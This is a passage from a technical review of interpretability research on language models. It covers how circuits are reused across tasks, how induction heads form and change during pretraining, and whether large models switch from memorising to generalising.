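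Tasks can also share heads just because they have the same answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between a symbolic task and one in ordinary language. Both tasks require a yes or a no, so the shared heads may only be involved in producing that kind of answer.

Changing the method used to find a circuit can alter the circuit more than changing the task. Li and Subramani's second method, relevance patching, estimates the effect of each part with a modified gradient. For the same task and model, its circuits overlapped with those from edge attribution patching by only 0.23, while edge attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Both methods still showed the same broad contrast between components and neurons. With relevance patching, reuse was 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons, and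 the specificity gaps were 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

Other methods find small groups of heads that are specific to one kind of task. *Beyond Patching* identified two heads for comparing numbers. Restoring the signal in those heads improved number comparison, but had no more effect on ten other tasks than restoring it in random heads. For the Mary-and-John task, the method found seven units, six of which were in the known 26-head circuit. These findings are compatible with Li and Subramani's results, because a few heads can carry the information that distinguishes one task from another while all the tasks depend on the same MLP blocks.

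Conversely, circuits that look separate can turn out to share a common core. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a group that had the same effect across relations.

### The same heads with different jobs

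Even when two tasks depend on the same heads, those heads may behave differently in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether links existed from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. They kept these facts the same and changed only the instruction, asking either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether A was directly linked to C.

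They then slightly changed the output of one head and measured how others responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction from asking for the path to asking for the direct link more than doubled the first head's influence on one later head and reduced its influence on another almost to zero. The pattern of influence also changed with the task in four other models of up to 14 billion parameters.

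In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the written instruction to check the first fact but altered each model's early activity so that it checked the second fact instead. The same later attention heads, with the same weights, then responded more to the second fact.

Finding the same heads in different tasks does not establish that they perform the same function in each. Whether the function counts as the same depends on how broadly it is described. Responding to the first fact and responding to the second are different functions, but both can be described as finding the fact that the task asks about. Under that broader description, these heads would be a good example of reusable components.

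### Reuse during the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani found that the same components recurred less often across examples as OLMo-2-1B trained. One might expect them to recur more often if training gradually replaced memorised answers with general circuits. OLMo-2-1B is an open model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Li and Subramani measured reuse at ten checkpoints and counted a component as part of the task's circuit only if it appeared in 95% of the examples. This is stricter than the 50% threshold behind the figure of 88.6%, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

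Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, or about 60 to 330 tokens per parameter, which is well past the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19–26% on the Mary-and-John task, 7–19% on addition, 0–15% on the multiple-choice tasks and 0–7% on logic.

The measure shows how often components recur across examples of one task, not whether different tasks share them, so the later decline does not mean that the model lost its general circuits. For most of training, the model also performed near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks, so the high early figures are unlikely to reflect a general method for solving them. An undertrained model may instead process all its inputs in much the same way.

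The Mary-and-John task is easier to interpret. Its larger circuit, drawn from the top 30% of components, was clearly necessary from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, with a necessity of 0.5–0.7, but reuse in the smaller, top-10% circuit declined over the same period. A model can therefore depend on a circuit throughout training even as the most important components vary more between examples.

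A short final stage of training on carefully selected text raised accuracy on the colour questions from 38% to 98% and reuse on that task to 30–33%. Reuse on the Mary-and-John task fell to 7%.

### Do shared circuits go with better generalisation?

A model that can add numerals cannot always do the same sum in words. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used this weakness to test whether sharing circuits between formats is related to generalisation. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 problems as numerals ("44 + 22") and as words in English, Spanish and Italian. For each format, they found the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answers.

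| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the numeral circuit are also in the English one. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would overlap by only 0.005. Models with more overlap between numerals and English words were also better at sums in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was weaker in Spanish (0.58) and not statistically significant in Italian.

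The link also held for individual problems. When a worded sum hardly engaged the numeral circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. When the sum did engage the circuit, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. Using the numeral circuit therefore seems nearly necessary for solving worded sums, but not sufficient. The model may, for example, misread the number words before adding them.

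The direction of cause is less certain. A model that fails to recognise a worded sum as arithmetic may do something else, which would lower both its accuracy and its circuit overlap. De Varda and colleagues confirmed by patching that the neurons' causal role in an answer predicts whether it is correct. They did not test whether adding the missing circuit to a failing model improved its answers, a test Merullo and colleagues ran with colours.

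De Varda and colleagues also stress that they identified shared neurons but not a shared algorithm. They know which neurons both formats use, but not which steps of the calculation those neurons carry out. Exoo and colleagues could work out the steps in their own model because it had only two layers and added only the numbers from 0 to 58.

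## When do reusable circuits form during pretraining, and do they last?

In Exoo and colleagues' small transformer, the adder formed first, and the model later used it for sums with variables. Whether a language model can build on its circuits this way depends on when they form and how long they last. Researchers know most about induction heads, which contribute to many tasks, including the Mary-and-John task.

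### How two heads continue a pattern

After the sequence "a b c a b", an induction head makes "c" a more likely next token. It relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Record of the preceding token | – | a | b | c | a |

The current token, at position 5, is "b". The induction head attends to position 3, because its record is also "b", and copies the token there, "c", to the output.

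This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for it by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attended to the token that should come next and raised that token's logit. The model can't have memorised a newly generated random sequence, so success on this test is a simple form of generalisation.

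### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined 34 transformers at many points in training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss.

At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this form of in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

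In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the name "Dursley" occurs several times, and the models were much better at completing it after the change. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two further experiments tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models normally form no induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models improved at in-context learning too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

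For their largest models they had only correlations, based on about 15 checkpoints each. As another possible explanation, they suggest that the models learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. In-context learning also commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and different heads may be responsible for that.

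### What sets the date

Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and studied four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, choosing an end year for a war that is later than its start year, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. The name-mover heads used in the Mary-and-John task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

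Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks any faster. On the Mary-and-John task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. This makes tokens per parameter a poor guide to when a circuit forms. Induction heads have formed by two billion tokens, which is about 29 tokens per parameter for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) but only 0.7 for a model with 2.8 billion. The larger model therefore has them long before it reaches the compute-optimal ratio of about 20, let alone the range called overtraining.

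The date in tokens is not fixed either. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training set-up and fitted a formula:

tokens at emergence ≈ 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Here *B* is the number of sequences in each update of the weights and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. For two of their set-ups, the formula gives:

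| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Tokens at emergence | Updates at emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 410 million | 780 |

When each update uses more tokens, induction heads form after fewer updates but more total tokens. A formula for predicting when they form had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size did not significantly improve its predictions. Induction heads did not form at all when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short texts rarely repeat a pair of words.

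### Which texts produce induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to individual training texts. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a head's score would change if one training text had slightly more weight. The most influential texts were full of repetition: XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and even strings of meaningless characters repeated over and over. (Repetition within a text is different from training on the same text many times, which can harm induction heads.)

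Because influence scores are only estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads form. When they blocked the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, from changing the weights, the heads formed late or stayed weak during that period. When they added extra copies of those texts, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random texts had almost no effect, which suggests that the timing depends on which texts are removed or added.

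These texts seem to affect the pace of development more than the final result, since the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. Induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of texts in the period. Influential texts from earlier or later in training worked as well as those from the moment of the sudden rise, so no special batch of data triggers the rise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal accumulates steadily until the circuit appears, and that repetitive text carries more of this signal.

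In-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed late. This strengthens Olsson and colleagues' case, because the researchers changed when the heads formed instead of only observing it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in some other way.

The researchers then asked another language model to describe the patterns in influential texts and write programs that generate more text with those patterns. Adding this artificial text raised induction scores by 10–16% in all four models, although the patterns came from the smallest model. This is consistent with a circuit that depends more on the structure of text than on its content. The retraining experiments only covered models with up to 160 million parameters. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues identified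 influential texts but did not test them.

### Moving the circuit into a new model

Transplanting an induction circuit provides the strongest evidence that it is reusable. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained models with 127 million parameters in two stages. Between stages, they discarded the tokeniser, input embeddings and output layer, so nothing tied to particular words could carry over. They then trained each model on new English text and compared it with one that started from random weights.

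The first stage still gave a large head start. After 10 million words of the second stage, models first trained on English had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss) than models that started from random weights. Training first on German or Turkish reduced perplexity by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit did not come from knowing English. Training first on sequences of grammatical labels, such as "noun" and "verb", reduced it by 20%, and an artificial language of nested brackets reduced it by 11%. Models first trained on English or grammatical labels formed induction heads earlier than those that started from random weights, but models first trained on brackets did not.

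To test whether the circuit was responsible, Fittschen and colleagues copied different parts of an English-trained model into a random one. They then measured how much of the head start each part reproduced after 30 million words of training:

| Parts copied | Share of the head start |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% |
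| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |

The heads need the first layer because it adds the same signal at every position. A previous-token head can use this constant signal to attend to the previous position, regardless of the tokens. Without it, the six heads did little.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, resetting the first layer and the six heads of the English-trained model to random values. Only 6% of the head start remained. The induction heads account for only part of this loss, since resetting the six heads alone left 59% of the head start, while resetting the first layer alone left 30%.

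In the last and most convincing experiment, Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit into a random model by hand. They measured how the English-trained model's circuit behaved on random tokens, then constructed weights to behave similarly, without copying any. This model gained 102% of the head start, matching the English-trained model to within the usual variation between runs. The benefit must therefore come from what the circuit does, not from knowledge of English in the copied weights.

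After 300 million words, the English-trained model was only 0.8% better than the randomly initialised model, which is within the noise. Most of its early advantage had disappeared when the randomly initialised model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words, so the lost advantage doesn't mean that the English-trained model had lost its circuit. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form at about 27 million words in this set-up. By 300 million words, the bracket-trained model had the lower perplexity, and its 3% advantage must have another cause.

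The transplant shows that a model can use an induction circuit on text it was not trained on, and even with a new vocabulary. But it involved only one circuit in one small model, and the copied parts included the whole first layer. The researchers tested the transplanted and hand-built circuits only at 30 million words.

### The same steps in different heads

Fittschen and colleagues also found that a circuit's location depends largely on chance. They trained three models from the same random starting body, with different embeddings, tokenisers and orders of data, and no induction head appeared in the same place in all three. When the models instead started from the same English-trained body, the heads stayed in nearly the same places, with an average overlap of 0.83. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared separately started runs in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* and found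 that heads matched least well in the middle layers.

Attention heads can lose their functions as training continues. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for finding the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its role to another head. The model's performance stayed much the same throughout.

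Tigges and colleagues also asked whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the Pythia models solved the Mary-and-John task in much the same steps as GPT-2 small, although the 160-million-parameter model did so without duplicate-token heads. At earlier checkpoints, the researchers used path patching to measure how much each step depended on the expected type of head, whichever heads were of that type at the time. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they didn't change dramatically when individual heads swapped roles.

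This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. However, the measurements began only once every type of head was present, so they can't rule out that the models used a different method before then. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and all the models came from one family. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

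Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied such a change more closely in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which looks at subject-verb agreement. (They are not the team that studied chains of two to four facts.) They used sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" although the nearest noun is singular. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters got 99% of the test pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, and 95% at the end of training.

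The model's circuit changed considerably during training. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried information about the subject to the verb's position, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the same neurons remained in the circuit but gradually switched from the old route to the new one. None of the models, including ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

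The circuits also tended to shrink. In the finished 1-billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues could reproduce most of the effect of changing the subject with 18 neurons and one attention head. This small circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. They compare the change to grokking, but the comparison is limited because a circuit can shrink without the model getting better at new examples. This model already solved almost all the test sentences when its circuit was large and diffuse.

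*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a similar change on another task. Recovering 80% of the model's performance took 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end. Two heads that helped early on later made the answer worse. Li and Subramani found in OLMo-2-1B that which parts matter can also vary more between examples.

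The set of induction heads in a model also changes during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched for these heads at ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three models had induction heads within about the first 2% of training, but the first set found had an overlap of only 0.29–0.33 with the final set.

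These sets contain just a few heads, so one change shifts the overlap a lot. In OLMo 1B, the set gained heads and lost none. OLMoE lost its two strongest early induction heads. They had put about 160 times as much attention on the right token as on an average one, but by the end they put little or no extra attention on it.

Xu found by ablation that some heads that had stopped looking like induction heads were still part of the circuit. These heads now found earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in continuing a pattern, so they still helped the model do that. Others had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever it is, and no longer mattered.

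A model can also keep the same induction heads as training continues. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a 124-million-parameter model whose training data changed partway through to a second, similar collection of web text. The same five induction heads were in place before the change and 8,000 steps after it.

### Abilities that appear and then collapse

In most of these cases, the model kept its ability while the parts changed, but sometimes the ability itself disappears. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories. They ran the training from five different starting points and tested eight structural abilities, such as ending a sentence in the right place. Three of the eight peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every run:

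| Ability | Score at its peak | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb, such as "can" | 87% | 66% |
| Putting adjectives in order | 89% | 64% |

By contrast, most of the word associations the researchers tested emerged consistently across runs and seemed to last. In two additional runs, they patched activity between the peak and final checkpoints and traced the loss of sentence endings to the first three layers. The effect was 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in the other, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. A different first-layer head was critical in each run.

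Li and Sreedhar present the result as a source of hypotheses about one small model and make no claim about larger ones. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes a similar disappearance in transformers trained on artificial data, which they could predict either by learning from the prompt or by storing answers in the weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. Gibson and colleagues saw the same shift in transformers trained on intermediate numbers of Markov chains.

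The Pythia models kept the abilities that Tigges and colleagues tested, except that the smallest became markedly worse at subject-verb agreement late in training. Small models may be more prone to such losses, but tests on a few simple tasks can't rule them out in larger models.

Whether a circuit forms early, whether its algorithm lasts and whether its particular components last are therefore separate questions that need different tests. Repeated accuracy tests show whether an ability survives, but they would have missed the change of attention heads in Pythia. A researcher who followed only the original heads might conclude that the model had lost the algorithm, when other heads were carrying out the same steps.

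## Do large language models switch from memorising to generalising during pretraining?

When small transformers grok, they fit their training answers first and generalise much later. Studying how one circuit develops can't show whether a large language model as a whole goes through a similar change. Three studies have looked for such a change during pretraining, with different results. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report that a model memorises groups of texts and only generalises from each group long afterwards. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) find that memorisation and basic grammar develop at about the same time. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that models swing repeatedly between shallow and general ways of answering.

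Part of the disagreement comes from the word "memorised", which means something different in each study:

| Study | Models | Sign of memorising or shallow answering | Sign of generalising | Reported order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | Low, stable loss on a training text | Lasting success on benchmark questions | Memorising first, then a long delay |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion | Exact repetition of 32 tokens | Success on a grammar test | Both together |
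| Wen and colleagues | OLMo 3 and Apertus, up to 70 billion | Preference for a tempting pattern | Preference for the answer the task requires | Back and forth |

### Delayed gains in OLMoE

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues examined ten OLMoE checkpoints, about 120,000 steps apart, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000.

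They covered four subjects: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. For each, they took 10,000 texts from the training data and measured the loss on every text at every checkpoint. A text counts as memorised from a given checkpoint if, there and at all later ones,

loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ 0.05

They chose the cut-off ε separately for each subject, so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the end of training.

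To measure generalisation, they used benchmark questions. OLMoE checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so the researchers first gave each one a short round of fine-tuning. They dated each question by the checkpoint from which the model answered it correctly, allowing at most one later mistake. Then they grouped texts and questions by date and matched the groups one to one, making the overall similarity in meaning as high as possible. Four of the pairs in mathematics were:

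| Texts count as memorised from step | Model answers matched questions from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this *local grokking*, because each group has its own delay and the model never switches to generalising all at once. In their view, harder texts take longer to memorise and then longer to generalise from.

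### Why the delay may not be grokking

A text with a low loss may be easier to predict than most, but the model hasn't necessarily memorised it. For chemistry, the researchers tried loss cut-offs between 1.5 and 2. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−1.5, or 22%, and at a loss of 2 it gives 14%. Even at 22% per token, the chance of generating a particular run of 32 tokens is about 10^−21.

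OLMoE goes through its training data roughly once. If the order is random, it has read about 1 in 200 of the sampled texts by step 5,000 and about a third by step 370,000. The model had therefore probably not read most texts in the first group when they already counted as memorised. A low loss on unread text is a form of generalisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called it that, but they distinguish it from success on new tasks.

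The sharp jump in benchmark accuracy also follows from how the questions were grouped. If a group contains only questions that the model answers correctly from step 490,000 onwards, its accuracy has to jump at step 490,000. The main analysis concentrates on questions that the model ends up answering reliably, and on texts that qualify early, which leaves more room for a late match than an early one. The order of the four pairs is more informative, because random matching would have only a 1 in 24 chance of putting four different question groups in ascending order. But all four pairs come from one subject, and the shortest delay equals the gap between two checkpoints, so the true delay could be much shorter.

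Sean Goedecke's blog post *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* raises a simpler objection while discussing the essayist Gwern's proposal to make large models grok. All language models learn to generalise during training, and they plausibly need to memorise some material first, so ordinary learning would look like grokking on these graphs. Similarly, a student may learn vocabulary in the first year and pass a literature exam in the third without having replaced memorised answers with a new method.

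OLMoE kept training on new text, and could have learned from it what the benchmark questions required. In Power and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the network trained on the same sums throughout, so any later improvement had to come from a change in how it used them.

A convincing test would compare, at the same checkpoint, the model's loss on texts it had already been trained on with its loss on similar texts it had not. A lower loss on the training texts would be evidence of memorisation. If the loss on the other texts fell to the same level much later, without new training text that taught the same skill, this would resemble grokking.

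### What the routing measures add

Li and colleagues also looked inside the model. For each text and layer, they ranked the experts by how much of the routing weight they received, and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70%. The lists for all the layers form the text's *pathway*. They used two measures:

- *Pathway distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's.
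- *Pathway consistency* describes how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next, judged by the router weights that select them.

After the loss on a group levelled off, the group's pathways became more alike and changed more smoothly between layers. With all subjects combined, the average distance between pathways changed only slightly, staying between roughly 525 and 555 throughout training. It fell most in the early layers and rose in the last one. The researchers take these changes as a sign that the model was finding computations that related texts could share.

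Both measures tracked benchmark scores closely. Correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 for distance and from 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency, compared with −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss. However, these correlations only include checkpoints after accuracy had begun its lasting rise, and the reported rank correlations are typical of series with only four to six checkpoints. Over so few points, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly, so the number of training steps would probably have predicted accuracy almost as well. The results also treat higher consistency as smoother routing, although by the published formula a higher value means more erratic routing.

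Some checks support the change in routing itself. Pathways for mathematics did not steadily become more like those for code, so the trend within subjects was not just a general drift of the router. How evenly the router spread its choices explained only about 6% of the variation in distance between pathways. A much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters, showed the same trends, and the researchers tested its checkpoints without fine-tuning them first. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), also cites work on other models in which encouraging related texts to take similar routes improved generalisation.

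It is therefore plausible that related texts come to share more experts. But Mohapatra and Bassett found that the same attention heads can have different functions in different tasks, and this could be true of experts too. To show that shared pathways cause generalisation in OLMoE, researchers would have to change the routing at an early checkpoint and see whether performance on new examples improves.

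### A closer imitation of a grokking experiment

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise the OLMoE study for fine-tuning the model before testing it and for having no held-out set. They built a substitute for a held-out set from BLiMP, which tests English grammar by checking whether a model gives the correct sentence in a pair the higher probability. For example, it should give "Raymond is selling this sketch" a higher probability than "Raymond is selling this sketches".

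The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. For each pair, they checked whether the decisive phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in that text. They treated pairs whose phrase appeared as training examples and the rest as new ones.

For five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter model generally reached 80% accuracy on the familiar pairs 100–900 steps before it did on the others. When the researchers divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they rarely got delays as long. A sixth kind of grammar showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

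This design is closer to a real grokking experiment, but familiar phrases also tend to contain more common words. A model might learn "sketch" before it learns a rarer noun, without having memorised "this sketch". Random groups don't control for this difference in word frequency. A phrase also counted as familiar if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if that was after the model had begun to get the pair right. The results show that models do better on familiar wording first, but not that they switch from stored answers to a rule. Showing that switch would require pairs with equally common words that differ only in whether the phrase has already appeared in training.

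### Memorisation and grammar in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues define memorisation much more strictly. Given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, the finished model has to produce exactly the next 32, always choosing the most likely token. From existing lists of such sequences, they drew 32 that occur more than five times in the training data ("recited") and 32 that occur at most five times ("recollected"). They compared these with 64 control sequences that occur about as often but that the finished model could not complete. They left out code and repetitive passages because a model may be able to continue these without having stored them.

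In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on the controls by training step 256 of 143,000. The loss on recollected sequences had also diverged by step 1,000. At step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the memorised tokens correctly, almost double the share for the controls.

Its grammar scores on BLiMP rose over the same period. They levelled off at about step 10,000 (roughly 20 billion tokens) according to the paper's results section, but at about step 5,000 (roughly 10 billion tokens) according to its discussion. Either way, the model did not finish memorising before it learned basic grammar. Eichin and colleagues suggest a first transition near step 5,000, when both abilities emerge, and a second near step 20,000, when the processes that build and erode memories stabilise.

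To study those processes, they broke down the effect of each update on the loss for a given text:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the text) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the update moves the weights in a direction that improves the model's prediction of that text. When the model trained on a sequence itself, alignment was typically 0.3–0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. Updates from the rest of the training data made the model worse at predicting the recited sequences, so it needed many copies to retain them. The same updates had little effect on the recollected ones, which may explain how a model can retain a text it has rarely seen.

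After step 20,000, training seems mostly to maintain and refine these memories. An intervention supports the idea that their location is settled early. Eichin and colleagues used scores from the first 2,000 steps to choose about 1 in 5,000 of the finished model's internal parameters and set them to zero. The model then lost nearly all the memorised sequences. With scores from later in training, zeroing 1 in 50,000 was enough, and interventions this small raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1.

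The sample contains only sequences that the finished model can still recall, so it misses anything the model memorised early and then forgot. The researchers also had to reconstruct the updates, because Pythia's developers did not release all the information needed to reproduce them. They could not confirm exact recall for 10–20% of the listed sequences, which they attributed to small numerical differences.

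These results make a simple two-stage account of Pythia unlikely, since memorisation and one kind of generalisation overlap so much. But BLiMP measures basic grammar, and the memorised sequences are arbitrary passages of English. A model could learn to recite passages and form grammatical sentences at the same time, and later replace memorised sums with a method for adding. To test for such a switch, researchers would have to follow one skill, such as addition, and compare how the model handles sums that are common in the training data with how it handles sums that never occur there. They would also need to use patching to check whether the model used the same circuit for both.

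### From 81% to zero and back

Wen and colleagues set up tests in which a tempting pattern and the actual task lead to different answers. In their "answer+1" test, the prompt gives a series of correctly solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new sum for the model to solve. A short version gives 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189 with their answers, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the sequence of answers gives 4, while subtracting gives 8. The full version has 32 solved sums, so the tempting answer is 33. Accuracy is the share of 494 questions for which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

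The results for OLMo 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, were:

| Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

The model went from mostly right to entirely wrong within 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training so far, and recovered just as fast. This happened at about 68 tokens per parameter, long after the compute-optimal point. A study with ten widely spaced checkpoints, like the OLMoE study, would probably have missed the drop.

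Other tests produced similar swings, which Wen and colleagues call *mode-hopping*. In one, the model has to follow prompt examples that label positive film reviews "negative" and vice versa. In another, it reads 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, none of which identifies him on its own, and then answers further questions. From 2 trillion tokens on, OLMo 3 32B named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions such as the name of his personal doctor swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The smaller OLMo 3 7B often stayed with the shallow answer throughout, while larger models had the same swings on harder tasks.

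The researchers call the two kinds of answer "parrot" and "intelligence", which suggests memorising and generalising. That reading fits the reversed labels, where the model may fall back on associations from its training data, better than it fits the answer+1 test, which measures which of two rules the model applies. Neither 33 nor 8 is a memorised answer in that test, because continuing a sequence in a new prompt is also a general ability, and induction heads do something similar with random tokens.

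### Are the swings real?

Wen and colleagues checked several ways in which the swings could be an illusion:

- *Noisy tests.* On ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems, accuracy was stable across pretraining. Results on the unusual tests are averages over four random choices of example prompts. The swings on two sets of film reviews also closely matched those on reworded versions of the same reviews, which random noise would not do.
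- *The choice of metric.* Accuracy can jump when a probability changes only slightly. But the swings remained when the researchers plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
- *Unstable optimisation.* One additional training step on random data hardly changed the answers, even with an unusually large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

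These checks make ordinary measurement noise very unlikely, but they show less about how much changes inside the model. Suppose two answers share nearly all the probability. If the right answer's logit goes from 2 above the other's to 2 below it, its probability falls from about 88% to 12%. Every question in the answer+1 test has the same kind of tempting wrong answer, so a moderate shift towards that kind of answer could flip most of the results at once. The one-step test also can't rule out a gradual drift over the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, and the partial success of averaging suggests that the weights are partly moving back and forth.

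The model does not seem to switch as a whole, either. Swings on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and swings on sentiment and topic labels were almost uncorrelated, so a checkpoint that follows reversed labels for film reviews may ignore them for news topics. The correlations were higher in larger models.

Still, the swings may matter beyond artificial tests. The researchers picked two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final one. In this comparison of a few checkpoints, more pretraining made the model worse at generalising from later training.

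### Can the training data or a measure of simplicity explain them?

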